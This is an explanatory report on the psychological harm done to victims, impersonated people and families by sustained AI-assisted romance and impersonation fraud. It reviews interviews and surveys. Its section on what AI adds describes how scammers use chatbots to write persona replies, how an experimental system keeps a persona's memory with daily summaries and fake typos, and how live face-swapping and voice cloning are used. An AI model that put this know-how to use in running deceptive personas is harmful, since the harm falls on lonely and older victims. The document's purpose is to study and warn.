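# Psychological harm from sustained AI impersonation and deception of individuals

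## What sustained AI impersonation is and whom it harms

Sustained AI impersonation means using artificial intelligence to maintain a false identity with one person over repeated contacts, lasting from days to years. The identity may be invented, such as a fictitious online boyfriend, or copied from someone the victim knows. Fraudsters do this mostly for money, but the deception may also cause psychological harm that recovering the money would not undo. It is hard to say how severe or lasting that harm is, because researchers have studied long deceptions by humans far more than those involving AI.

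### A hypothetical campaign

The campaign below is hypothetical, and Ruth and everyone around her are fictional.

Ruth is 68, a widow and a retired bookkeeper. In March she gets a text apparently meant for somebody else and tells the sender he has the wrong number. He apologises, and they get talking. He says he is Daniel, a marine engineer working near Singapore. He writes every morning and evening, and he remembers her dog's name and the date of her hip operation. In May she asks to see him, and he video-calls her for four minutes. His face matches the photographs. In June Daniel mentions that he trades cryptocurrency and helps her put in $500, and a week later she withdraws $560 without trouble. By September she has put in $84,000, and the trading site requires a "tax" before she can withdraw any of it.

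Ruth hesitates. Two days later she gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson Tom, in tears. He says he has hit a cyclist and needs bail within the hour, and he begs her not to tell his mum. Ruth hangs up, rings Tom on his usual number and finds that he is at work. Then she remembers that Daniel had asked a lot of questions about Tom's new car. That evening she and her daughter search for Daniel's photographs and find them on the page of a Portuguese dentist who has never heard of her.

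### Invented personas, known people and single calls

Daniel is an *invented persona*, a false identity that Ruth first met through the deceiver. The call in Tom's voice is *impersonation of a known person*, someone the victim already knows or knows of. The difference matters most when Ruth tries to check who is contacting her. Because Tom exists, she can ring him as a *second-channel check*, which confirms who someone is by a route the deceiver does not control. If the family had agreed on a *code word*, a secret word that proves identity in a call or message, she could have asked for that instead. Neither check would have helped much with Daniel, because the people who made him up control every route to him.

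Impersonating a celebrity is an intermediate case, because the victim can know of the person but cannot easily contact them to check. Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026) describes Maria, a Filipino domestic worker who had live video calls with a man using the face of Dubai's crown prince.

The call in Tom's voice also differs from the rest of the campaign in length. It is a version of the "grandparent scam". LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* that attackers in this scam pose as a relative in a legal or medical emergency. Such a call works through panic and may be over in an hour. Daniel has been part of Ruth's day for six months, and she has made plans around him. When she finds out about the deception, she loses those plans too, so evidence about single calls is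 a poor guide to the effects of sustained impersonation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), nevertheless counts distress calls in a relative's voice under the same heading as romance scams.

Impersonation of a known person can also be sustained. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a catalogue of harms from synthetic voices, describes a scheme in which callers pose as police or other officials. They support the first call with forged credentials, force the victim to stay under constant video and audio surveillance, cut the victim off from other people, and then demand money. This is close to *coercive control*, a pattern of isolation, monitoring, manipulation and threats by which one person dominates another over time.

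### The three stages of a campaign

In *romance fraud*, the deceiver builds a false romantic relationship to take the victim's money. Ruth encountered a form called *romance-baiting*, where the deceiver spends weeks building trust and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many people call this "pig butchering", a name that some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations, divides romance-baiting into Hook (first contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction).

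Workers approach many people by sending "wrong number" texts or setting up dating profiles. In the first few conversations, they find out a target's job, family, daily schedule and experience of investing. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer or remain suspicious. They move promising targets to an encrypted app, away from the safeguards of the platform where they met.

Building trust takes weeks or months. The worker writes often enough to become part of the target's routine, mirrors their interests and shares a made-up past. The worker gradually brings up money, presenting the persona as good at making it and glad to teach the target.

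A senior colleague usually takes over the chat to extract the money. The investment site is fake, though the first small withdrawals often go through, as Ruth's $560 did. The scammers then press the victim to invest more, and whenever the victim tries to take money out, they demand a new fee or freeze the account. This continues until the victim runs out of money or stops replying.

Other researchers divide the process into more stages. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), for instance, uses seven. For psychological harm, though, the important boundary is probably between trust-building and extraction, because most of the attachment forms before anyone mentions a payment. Someone who drops out in month three has lost no money and has no theft to report, but has still spent three months confiding in an impostor.

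### What AI adds at each point

People ran these scams before AI could hold a conversation, and to a large extent they still do. Many of them are trafficked workers in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. AI first changes the cost. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out that running a scam at scale used to mean paying people to talk to victims. A *large language model* (LLM) is attractive because it can take over the talking. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, including as a made-up person if told to.

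In Ruth's campaign, the scammers could have used the LLM from the first text, to write hundreds of differently worded "wrong number" messages. During trust-building, the common practice is still partly manual. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed paste the victim's messages into a chatbot, ask for a reply, and copy it back. They also use the chatbot to polish their tone (one style they request is "upper-class professional") and to write in languages they don't speak, including Arabic, Spanish and Italian. As a result, victims lose an old warning sign, which was clumsy phrasing from someone claiming to be a native speaker.

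Memory takes more engineering, because an LLM can only take in a limited amount of text at once and doesn't track the passing of days on its own. For an experiment, Gressel and colleagues built an automated partner that works around both limits. Each morning the program writes new instructions containing the persona's backstory, a plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day's chat and the last twenty messages, then adds new messages as they arrive. If Ruth mentions her hip operation in April, that day's summary can include it so that Daniel can ask about it in June. Another part of the program adds typing delays and small typos, and a third sends a friendly message after a long silence. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes criminal systems developing in the same direction, from single phishing messages to software that maintains a persona, looks up stored information about the victim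 and continues the conversation across several channels.

Daniel's four-minute video call would have needed a *deepfake*, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Scam workers use face-swapping for brief "verification" calls like this one. A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tried face-swapping software that its makers market to scammers. Running on a gaming laptop, it put his face on another man live during a Microsoft Teams call, and the swapped face stayed intact when the man pinched his cheek and covered his nose.

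*Voice cloning* is a separate technique that uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of it. A deceiver may have one technique without the other. On Maria's calls, the lips matched the words, but the voice was not the prince's. A clip from social media might have been enough to produce the call in Tom's voice.

AI may also increase the number of victims. According to IC3, it lets investment scammers generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Some scam operations have also tried having one worker answer several victims at the same time with an LLM's help. This changes little for any one victim, but even a modest average harm adds up if the same staff can keep up ten times as many impersonations.

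### Who can be harmed

The person deceived is the obvious victim. One reason to expect harm beyond the lost money is *betrayal trauma*, the theory that harm is worse when it comes from someone the victim trusted or depended on. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd developed it to explain how people respond to childhood abuse, and *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, applies it to fraud. The theory fits imperfectly, because Ruth did not depend on Daniel for survival as a child depends on a parent. But Ruth also has to accept that the man she trusted never existed, whereas a betrayed child or spouse had a real parent or partner. The fit is stranger still with a cloned voice, because the betrayer sounded like Tom, who had betrayed nobody.

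Tom and the dentist belong to the second group, the people impersonated, whose face, voice or name the deceiver uses. An invented persona often has a real stranger's face, and that stranger may hear about it only when an angry victim gets in touch. LaRubbio and colleagues call the pairing of deceived grandparent and copied grandchild "dual victimization". People who are impersonated can suffer even when nobody loses money. The voice actor Erica Lindbeck deleted her Twitter account after someone used AI to make a video in which a copy of her voice sang lyrics she had not agreed to. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of professional voice actors, one participant worried about "not being able to verify your own voice because someone has stolen it". This worry is partly practical, because some banks check customers by voice.

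The third group is the family. Ruth's daughter may have to help with the mortgage and may have spent the summer arguing with her mother about Daniel. Relatives also file many of the reports. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) notes that someone else filed about 16% of the 2024 reports about people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any younger group. One person can belong to two groups, as Tom does.

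### The outcomes that researchers measure

Studies of fraud victims tend to examine the same outcomes. *Distress* is the broadest, meaning mental strain that may or may not amount to an illness. *Depression* means lasting low mood and loss of interest, and *anxiety* means persistent worry that is hard to control. Surveys usually measure depression and anxiety with short questionnaires about recent symptoms. A high score is a warning sign, but diagnosis requires a clinician.

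*Post-traumatic stress* includes intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and a body that stays on alert. Under the main American diagnostic manual, the full diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, which most fraud victims have not had. This is a reason to distinguish "trauma-like symptoms" from the disorder itself, even where the symptoms look much the same.

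*Shame* is the feeling of being foolish or worthless for having fallen for the deception, and it makes people put off telling anyone. *Loss of trust* can be narrow or broad. Ruth may stop trusting men who write to her online, or she may lose *generalised trust*, the belief that most people can be trusted, which would affect much more of her life. The last harm is *suicidal thinking*, which researchers should distinguish from suicide attempts and deaths. Bai and colleagues point out that detecting suicide risk may require very large datasets or long follow-up, so an ordinary survey of a few hundred victims can easily miss it.

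### Why direct evidence is scarce

The technique is new. In the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, LLMs became the main writing tool only in 2024, so nobody can yet have followed those victims for five years. Bai and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2025, and none of the 21 they included is about AI impersonation fraud.

The vast majority of frauds also go unreported, according to the FTC, which cites a 2021 paper by Anderson in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints organisation). Because so many frauds go unreported, the agency's estimate of what fraud cost older Americans in 2024 ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The psychological harm must be even more uncertain, since no agency counts it.

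Those who do come forward often cannot say whether AI was involved. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, who exchanged messages for eight months with a man she never met or spoke to. Someone in her position cannot tell from text alone whether the messages come from one man, a team or a model. IC3 believes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, because investment complaints mentioning AI made up only $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. That inference is not very strong, since the same gap would appear if most of those frauds used no AI. The line between AI impersonation and an old-fashioned scam is also unclear, since a worker who copies every reply out of a chatbot could be counted under either.

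Experiments could settle some of this, but no ethics board would let researchers romantically deceive volunteers for six months to study the effects. Gressel and colleagues limited their experiment to seven days of platonic chat for similar reasons.

So most of the evidence has to come from related subjects. One is *elder financial exploitation*, in which an older person loses money to a stranger or someone they know through deception or abuse of trust.

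| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with romance fraud victims | What a long deception and its discovery are like from the inside | Mostly people willing to talk; no guide to how common a reaction is |
| Cross-sectional studies, which measure people once | Whether fraud victims are in worse health than other people | Cannot show which came first: depression may make fraud more likely |
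| Follow-up studies, which measure the same people again | Whether health or trust changed after the fraud | Few exist, and other events may explain the change |
| Studies of elder financial exploitation | How older victims fare | Often mix deception by strangers with theft by relatives |
| Research on coercive control and on long deceptions that took no money | What domination or betrayal does apart from financial loss | The deceiver was usually a real partner, present in the victim's life |
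| Experiments with AI personas, and interviews with scam workers | Whether people trust an AI that poses as human, and how criminals use one | Short and deliberately harmless, or told from the scammer's side |
| Reported AI cases and complaints | That a given kind of harm happens at all | A small, self-selected group, often with the AI unconfirmed |

Evidence about human deceivers should apply best to the months before discovery. Until September, Ruth would have experienced much the same relationship whether a man or a model wrote Daniel's messages. The evidence applies less reliably after that. The victim of a human scammer can at least suppose that somebody read what she wrote, while Ruth may have to accept that for much of the time nobody did. That could make the loss worse or make it easier to let go of, and older fraud research gives little basis for saying which.

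## What romance fraud victims say in interviews

The few interview studies of romance fraud victims are small, and almost all the deceivers in them were probably human. Victims describe in detail how they became attached, how they dealt with their doubts and what they missed afterwards.

### Who agreed to talk

In *The Online dating romance scam*, Whitty and Buchanan (2015) interviewed 20 victims for three to five hours each. The victims were aged 38 to 71, and all but one were in the UK. The false relationships lasted from a couple of months to three years. Sixteen participants lost money, from £300 to £240,000. The other four lost none, at first because they couldn't raise the money when the scammer asked for it.

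In the United States, social work researcher Rebecca Cole interviewed 19 victims online between November 2023 and March 2024. In *A qualitative investigation of the emotional, physiological, financial, and legal consequences* (Cole, 2024), she grouped their accounts by the four types of consequence in the title. She added social consequences in a conference paper on 19 interviews, *Understanding Victims’ Lived Experiences Following Online Romance Scam Victimization* (Cole, 2025). Everyone in her sample had lost money, on average $139,126. The losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of $224,384, which is larger than the average. A few very large losses must have raised the average, and the typical participant probably lost much less.

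For her master's dissertation in Malta, *Romance Fraud*, Gauci (2023) interviewed six women aged 40 to 60, asking each a single open question and letting her tell her story. She also interviewed a police officer, a lawyer, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a counsellor and a social worker. Such professionals can compare many victims, though they mostly meet the ones in trouble. Gauci and Vella (2025) also examined romance fraud in a later journal article with the same title.

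Recruitment affected who was in all three samples. Police introduced some of Whitty and Buchanan's participants, including people whom officers had identified from intelligence and then told about the fraud. Victims who are still in touch with the scammer when police contact them are probably more attached than those who became suspicious early and stopped replying. The other participants had answered an earlier survey and volunteered for further research. The study in Malta recruited through the Victim Support Agency, which probably favoured women who had already asked for help.

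Suppose romance fraud devastates 100 out of 1,000 victims, and one in ten of those 100 agrees to an interview, compared with one in a hundred of the other 900. The researcher would interview 19 people, ten of them devastated, so devastation would seem typical even though it affects only a tenth of victims.

The bias can also run the other way, because people who are too ashamed to tell anyone, or who still believe in the relationship, rarely volunteer. Small samples can also miss less common reactions. If a reaction affects one victim in twenty, even a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of missing it. Whitty and Buchanan accept this limit and decline to count how many participants had each reaction, so their "most" and "some" describe only the people they interviewed.

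### Attachment

Whitty and Buchanan's participants often called the fictitious partner their ideal partner. Many also compared the relationship to therapy, because they could say anything about themselves without being judged. One man, Harvey, didn't much mind about the money and said the relationship had given him a more positive outlook, because somebody thought differently of him than the people around him did.

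Jean Booth, discussed earlier, had similar reasons. Linderman wrote her story for the Associated Press, and the full version in Fortune, *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (2026), draws on a year of reporting and a review of more than 10,000 messages. Booth was 43 when "Donnie", supposedly a paratrooper, wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. She was newly divorced after a 24-year relationship, and had just moved across the country and lost her job. His first message called her beautiful, which nobody had done for a long time. They exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days, about 44 a day, but never met.

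Much of what these victims valued was patience, praise and a reply at any hour. An LLM can easily provide all three, so this part of the interview evidence should apply fairly well to AI personas.

### Doubt

Victims can have doubts long before they find out about the fraud. Booth had them for months. By March her sisters and friends were telling her that Donnie was a scammer, and she thought they could be right. Donnie pointed out that they had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. Turning a victim against her friends is a familiar tactic in coercive control. When she remarked that he seemed to want her mainly for money, he asked how she could love a man and not believe him, and she apologised.

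In April Booth wrote to a woman connected to Donnie on Instagram. The woman replied that he was "a bot" and that scammers had used his photos many times. Booth then paid for two image-search services and found a picture of the same man posing with another woman at a wedding. Donnie said that someone was stealing his photos. The next day he asked for almost $9,000. Booth demanded a timestamped photo taken on the spot. He told her she was spiralling, and she sent the money without getting the photo.

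Much of Booth's evidence was what Donnie wouldn't do. He cancelled a promised FaceTime call and never took the photo. Live face-swapping software might have let him do both. A victim of an AI persona with such software could therefore have fewer grounds for doubt, or notice them later, and be more attached by the time they discovered the deception. No interview study has tested this, but it follows fairly directly from what made Booth suspicious.

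On April 26, Booth drove to an address Donnie had once given her for a cash transfer. A woman named Elizabeth let her in and said that Donnie was the love of her life. Elizabeth believed they had been together for almost a year. She had drained her savings for him and had also unknowingly been passing Booth's money along.

### Discovery and grief

When a stranger arrived to talk about Donnie, Elizabeth first thought that Donnie had been killed in action. Judy, one of Whitty and Buchanan's participants, thought the police had come to the wrong person. Participants in that study also described shock, anger, fear and embarrassment. Most felt depressed, and a few had considered suicide. Suicidal thoughts and lost sleep also came up in Cole's interviews. Surveys are needed to measure how often such reactions occur.

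Whitty and Buchanan's best-known idea is the "double hit" of losing a relationship as well as money. Many participants compared the loss of the relationship to a death. Judy, a widow, recognised the grief she had felt when her husband died. Paul knew he had probably been writing to a man, but said he still "kind of missed the person that has been created".

Victims get little support for this kind of grief because nobody else knew the partner, and friends tend to think there is nothing to mourn. Rose had kept her partner's pictures in her house for a year, and her sister could not understand how she still had feelings for someone who wasn't real. Ally Armeson of the charity FightCybercrime.org, who has worked with 880 victims of online crime, calls the lost partner "a ghost they can't even mourn" in Fortune's account of Booth.

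The best evidence that the relationship matters separately from the money comes from the four participants who paid nothing. They too felt victimised, and most described much the same psychological impact as those who had paid. But they had volunteered for a study of victims because they felt like victims, so the sample leaves out people who paid nothing and recovered quickly. Whitty and Buchanan also write that the severity of the impact did not depend on the sum lost, though this is an impression from 20 interviews that they could not test statistically.

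The researchers do not claim that romance fraud is more traumatic than every other fraud, and their study could not have shown this because they interviewed no victims of other frauds. They cite earlier research that points to a wide range of reactions. Button, Lewis and Tapley (2014) studied fraud in general and found broken relationships and mental health problems in some victims, while others reported no psychological hardship. Ganzini and colleagues (1990) found major depression and some suicidal thinking among people who had lost money in a Ponzi scheme, which involved no romantic deception. So a false relationship is not necessary for severe harm. It may well add to the harm, but estimating how much would require a study that includes victims of both romance fraud and other frauds.

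The clearest post-traumatic stress in Whitty and Buchanan's sample was among three women who had travelled to Ghana because they believed they needed to sign for a large sum of money. Armed men held them in a house for several days, and one of the women was still afraid of all black men years later. They had faced the kind of physical threat that a full PTSD diagnosis requires. An AI persona that exists only online would not by itself expose anyone to such a threat, so these women's symptoms should not count as evidence of the effects of online deception alone.

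### Shame, concealment and family

Most participants blamed themselves more than the criminal. Judy described wanting to shut herself away and asking herself how she could have been so stupid. Booth called herself a stupid girl with a bleeding heart. Other people often blamed them too. Rose said the reaction to her story in the newspapers, which included the phrase "more money than sense", had pretty much destroyed her.

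Sexual activity on webcam made the shame worse. Some participants had undressed or performed sexual acts on camera at the scammer's request, and they later described this as sexual abuse. One of them, Judy, had asked the scammer at the time whether he was alone. Afterwards she felt that a gang of men had been laughing at her, and she compared it to gang rape. Not knowing who was watching was part of the harm, and a victim who learned that software had written the messages would still not know who had the video.

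Out of shame, many participants had told nobody the whole story except the police and the interviewer. One woman had dropped a close friend who lived nearby because the friend said the relationship was a scam. When the friend turned out to be right, the woman was too embarrassed to tell her, so she lost the person most likely to comfort her. Elizabeth let the Associated Press use only her first name because her friends and colleagues still don't know about the fraud.

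Participants had some reason to keep the fraud secret. Betty hid it from her children because she had lost their inheritance and expected them to be furious. By a later interview she had told them part of it, and they had stopped speaking to her. Jane's daughter asked how Jane could spend enough money on a stranger to have bought each of her children a house. Whitty and Buchanan found that telling someone unsupportive left victims worse off than telling nobody, and only one participant's family gave support that clearly helped her recover.

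It is hard to separate the psychological effects of the deception from those of the lost money and the family's anger about it. Cole's participants reported strained relationships, stigma, debts and less control over their own finances. Gauci lists isolation, unemployment and homelessness among the social consequences. Booth gave up her rent money, put her belongings in storage and went to live with her parents in Ohio, with whom she had a tense relationship. Someone in her situation would probably feel low even if the deception itself had not harmed her, and an interviewer who hears about all of it together cannot tell how much each part contributed.

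### Why some victims go on believing

Booth stayed in contact with Donnie after meeting Elizabeth. The two women sent him an angry selfie and compared notes for days, but neither blocked him, and Booth admitted that she still wanted to help him. Then Elizabeth stopped replying to Booth. She had changed her number after a different scammer phoned her, but Booth didn't know that and began to wonder whether Elizabeth had ever been a victim. In May, Booth joined a ten-week support group for romance scam victims. After attending, she texted Donnie goodnight, even though she had already reported him to the police. She kept sending money until August, and the contact ended only when Donnie drifted away.

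Part of the explanation is what she stood to lose. When she found the wedding photo in April, she had a week left in her home and nowhere else to go, because she had been planning to move into Donnie's house. If he wasn't real, she had no partner and no place to live, her savings had gone to a thief, and the friends she had been avoiding were right. Even a small chance that he was telling the truth mattered a lot to her, and each payment let her hold on to that chance a little longer.

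Most of Whitty and Buchanan's participants struggled to connect the scammer with the persona, even when they knew that the scammer was of another race or sex. Rose had seen pictures of real scammers, but when she reread the emails, she still imagined the man in the persona's photographs writing them. Lucy expected criminals to be nasty, but the man who had written to her was kind. She wondered whether he had started out genuine and somebody had taken over his account.

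Rose eventually tracked down the man in the photographs and sent him unwanted romantic emails. Victims also contact other people whose pictures scammers use. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) profiles Hunter Bigham, a sales executive in Mississippi who at the peak heard from up to 15 victims a day. A woman once screamed at him in the street in Palm Springs that she had told her friend he wasn't real. She had been trying to talk the friend out of a romance with a scammer who used his pictures.

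Two of Whitty and Buchanan's participants said that they knew the relationship was false and would pay to have it continue. One of them was a heterosexual man whom the police had already told that he was writing to another man. Whitty and Buchanan call this "bargaining", after a stage in a well-known model of grief. They use "denial", another of the stages, for victims who don't accept that the scam was real or can't separate the persona from the criminal, and they warn that denial leaves people open to further fraud. Proof of the scam might work on someone who doubts the facts, but it would do little for Rose, who accepted the facts and kept her feelings, and even less for someone willing to pay for a relationship they know is false.

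Scammers exploit the attachment that remains. Many of Whitty and Buchanan's participants experienced a "second wave", in which the criminal realised that the victim knew and tried a new story. One posed as a police officer who could recover the money for a fee. Another confessed to the scam but said he had really fallen in love. Vera bought her scammer a webcam after he revealed who he was. The UK's organised crime agency had told her to stop talking to him, but she believed he loved her, and she was afraid of being alone again. When Booth accused a second man of being a scammer, he admitted it at once and told her about his life in Lagos. They were soon writing every day, and in October she sent him $400 to buy shoes for a market stall.

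These confessions worked because the person behind the persona might have cared about the victim. A victim who accepts that software wrote most of the messages has less reason to hope that the writer's feelings were real. That might make it easier to let go and prevent this kind of second wave. But scammers could script a confession for an LLM as easily as a courtship, and few victims could tell it from a human's.

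Victims might also find it harder to replace an AI persona with a truer picture of who deceived them. The children of Martina, the participant who seemed to be coping best, told her to imagine a repulsive criminal whenever she thought of her partner. The image was a racist caricature, but Martina said it let her get rid of the man who didn't exist. If a team and a chatbot had written the messages together, it is unclear whom her children could have told her to imagine.

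### A psychiatric case at the severe end

*Erotomania* is a rare delusion in which someone believes that another person, usually of higher status, is in love with them. *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud* (Alotti, Osvath and colleagues, 2024) describes a 70-year-old retired cook in Hungary who developed it during a scam. She had taken medication for long-term low mood and anxiety for years, but had no history of psychosis. After her husband gave her a smartphone, she began leaving admiring comments on profiles that used the name and picture of a world-famous musician in his thirties. Somebody replied, and the messages became intimate. A "secretary" rang to arrange a phone call, during which a man declared his love. She dieted, bought cosmetics and felt that her life had started again.

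The scammer then began asking her for money. Her husband went to the police without telling her, and the profiles disappeared, but the scammer returned with a new one. Her husband even sent money himself, hoping to end the demands. She accused him of standing between her and the man she loved, threatened suicide and took an overdose.

In hospital, doctors diagnosed mild cognitive impairment as well as the delusion. Confronting her with the facts did not change her mind at first. The doctors gave her a low dose of an antipsychotic alongside her antidepressant, and once she trusted them, they worked with her on the deception and the lost relationship. The couple also had counselling. Four weeks into treatment, her mood had recovered and she partly accepted that the relationship had been a fraud. Because she received these treatments together, and the hospital stay may also have interrupted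 the messages, it is unclear what helped most.

The diagnosis is less clear-cut than in classic erotomania, where the patient has had little or no contact with the loved one. This woman had received declarations of love from someone she had reason to think was the musician. A false belief based on planted evidence is not in itself a delusion, and many mentally healthy victims hold one. Her doctors had better grounds for the diagnosis than the belief itself, because she held on to it firmly after they had explained the fraud and psychological tests showed psychotic symptoms. A convincing live video call, seemingly from the musician, would have made the diagnosis harder.

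This case shows that erotomania can follow romance fraud, and it suggests how. The scammer's script closely matched the delusion, since in both a famous man declared his love first and kept repeating it. But the case doesn't show that the fraud was enough to cause the illness, because the patient was also lonely and depressed and had small-vessel damage in her brain, and erotomania about celebrities existed long before the internet. Alotti and colleagues saw three patients with the condition after romance fraud, two of whom had attempted suicide, but only this woman agreed to publication. They do not say how many other romance fraud victims they treated, so the rate can't be estimated from these three cases.

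## What surveys and follow-up studies find about fraud victims' health and trust

Surveys of thousands of people mostly find that fraud victims are in worse mental health than non-victims. The size of the difference varies more between surveys, and few can show that the fraud caused it. Because the surveys cover frauds of every kind, probably only a small share of the victims had dealt with a false identity for months, and many had only received a fake invoice or bought a bad product from their own bank.

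### The 2026 review and its claim about betrayal

Bai and colleagues started from 5,467 records in four databases. They removed duplicates, screened 5,215 titles and abstracts, read 958 papers in full and kept 21. They included only papers that reported how victims fared after the fraud, which excluded the large literature on who falls for scams. The 21 studies measured different outcomes in different ways, so the reviewers summarised the findings in words instead of calculating an average effect.

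They mainly conclude that victims' distress depends more on betrayal, manipulation and lost trust than on the amount of money lost. If that is right, an AI persona that takes little money could still do serious harm, and a refund would repair only part of it. The interviews with romance fraud victims support this conclusion, since people who had paid nothing also felt victimised.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, though. The review cites two Spanish studies of people misled by their banks to support its claim that money plays a weak role. One covered only 188 people. The other, a large survey in Madrid, found that distress rose with the financial damage, and its interviewers did not ask about betrayal.

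The review's summary table also contains mistakes. It lists a European survey of 26,735 people as a study of older adults, although the respondents were adults of all ages. It gives an implausibly small sample of eight for a "quantitative survey" of identity theft. The labels for two 1990 papers by the psychiatrist Linda Ganzini and her colleagues are reversed between the table and the reference list. These mistakes don't undo the general finding that victims fare worse, but the original studies are a more reliable source for how much worse.

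### Whether the money matters

Sarriá, Recio and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Fraud, Mental Health, and Quality of Life*, used Madrid's 2017 telephone health survey. A random half of the respondents, 4,425 people aged 15 to 79, answered extra questions about bank fraud, and 485 of them (10.8%) said it had affected them since 2006. Common examples were "preferred shares", a risky investment that banks had sold to small savers, and mortgages with "floor clauses", which stop the interest rate from falling below a set level.

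Everyone also answered the 12-item General Health Questionnaire, which asks about symptoms over the previous four weeks. The researchers counted a score above two as a probable mental disorder in need of care. They compared non-victims with the 304 victims who had named a fraud on the survey's list and rated the damage to their family's finances.

| Damage to family finances | People | Probable mental disorder | Adjusted ratio to non-victims | Quality of life score (9 to 45, higher is worse) |
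|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 3,940 | 20.4% | 1 | 20.3 |
| None or light | 150 | 20.6% | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.49) | 20.4 |
| Moderate | 73 | 28.8% | 1.41 (0.97 to 2.07) | 22.4 |
| Severe or very severe | 81 | 31.2% | 1.62 (1.17 to 2.25) | 23.2 |

The ratios take account of age, sex, social class and whether the person was born in Spain. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

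Victims with little financial damage were no more distressed than people who reported no fraud. About 31% of victims with severe damage had a probable disorder, compared with 20% of non-victims. The severely affected group had known about the fraud for more than five years on average, so the difference was not just a short-term reaction.

Respondents rated the damage to their household and did not have to give a sum. A loss of €20,000 ruins some families and barely affects others, so the share of wealth lost may predict distress better than the amount does. That may be why interviewers who compare victims by the amount lost see little pattern. According to Knowable Magazine's *The sucker's dilemma*, the criminologist Mark Button and others have found that psychological impact generally rises with the share of wealth lost, although other things affect it too.

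*The scammers' psychological warfare*, a 2026 review by Hanoch, Wood and other psychologists and fraud researchers, describes more evidence of this kind. In a survey of 600 American victims by FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers, people who had lost large amounts were more likely to report emotional harm. Ganzini's group found a higher risk of distress in people who had lost a lot relative to their net worth, felt their standard of living had dropped or had been depressed before. When Modic and Anderson surveyed 10,000 people about internet fraud, respondents rated the emotional impact above the financial impact for every type of fraud. But they rated pyramid and Ponzi schemes highest on both, which suggests that emotional and financial impact are related.

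One weakness of the Madrid survey is that victims rated the damage themselves. Someone who is already depressed may describe the same loss as more severe, and this alone would produce some of the pattern in the table. The survey is also about banks. Sarriá and colleagues argue that clients often had a long relationship with their branch and felt betrayed by it, but a relationship with a bank adviser is very different from one with a fictitious boyfriend.

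*The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* (Balcombe, 2025) is a much smaller study of something closer to sustained impersonation. It collects accounts from 25 Australian victims of a single investment scam, in which callers posed as advisers from a licensed company and built rapport over time. Anxiety and depression lasted a month or two in victims who were satisfied with what their bank recovered, and much longer in those who lost heavily. Trauma symptoms were still common one to two years later, whether or not the victim had lost much. This is roughly what one would expect if losing the money and discovering the deception cause separate harms. The evidence is thin, because Balcombe was one of the victims and the others mostly described their own symptoms in a questionnaire.

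Comparing victims who did and did not get refunds is another way to separate the effects of losing money from those of being deceived, but the findings conflict and the question remains open. If the loss explained all the distress, victims who got everything back should recover. In Madrid, 28.4% of the 63 fully compensated victims had a probable disorder, compared with 26.9% of the 102 who got nothing, but these groups are small. In the Spanish study of 188 victims, according to Hanoch and colleagues, those who had received compensation had better health and quality of life.

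The type of fraud also seems to matter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *The association between experiences of being defrauded and depressive symptoms*, analysed a national survey of 15,322 middle-aged and older people in China, whose average age was about 61. About 1,440 of them (9.4%) had experienced fraud. Depressive symptoms were more common among victims overall, and the link was clear for fundraising fraud and for pyramid and sales schemes. The researchers found little connection for telecommunications fraud, which made up 74% of cases.

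Both explanations fit this result. People often join pyramid schemes through somebody they know, so the betrayal may be worse, but they may also lose more money than they would to a stranger on the phone. The result also shows that an average over all 1,440 victims can be misleading, because it mostly describes the roughly 1,060 who had experienced telecommunications fraud. A victim of romance-baiting would also have met the scammer through a phone, but the long contact and large loss would make the case more like an investment scheme.

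Bai and colleagues are probably right that betrayal adds to the harm, but none of these surveys measured betrayal and financial damage in the same victims, so we can't tell from them which does more harm. The Madrid results are good reason to doubt that losing money does little harm.

### How common serious reactions are

Findings on fraud victims' health and trust depend heavily on who counts as a victim. The broadest definition comes from a 2019 telephone survey for the European Commission of 26,735 adults in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Kemp and Erades Pérez (2023) reanalysed it in *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*. More than half of respondents (55.5%) had experienced at least one of nine kinds of scam in the previous two years. This included people who had only received a bill for something they never ordered, even if they didn't pay it.

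Most of these people lost no money, and only about 1% lost more than €2,000. Asked how the experience had affected them, 68.5% said it had irritated them and 55.6% said it had made them angry. Fewer reported stress (30.4%) or embarrassment (15.7%), and 6.2% said it had harmed their physical health. These figures have no comparison group because only victims could answer the question. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what the fraud had caused, which may be easy for anger but is much harder for back pain or poor sleep.

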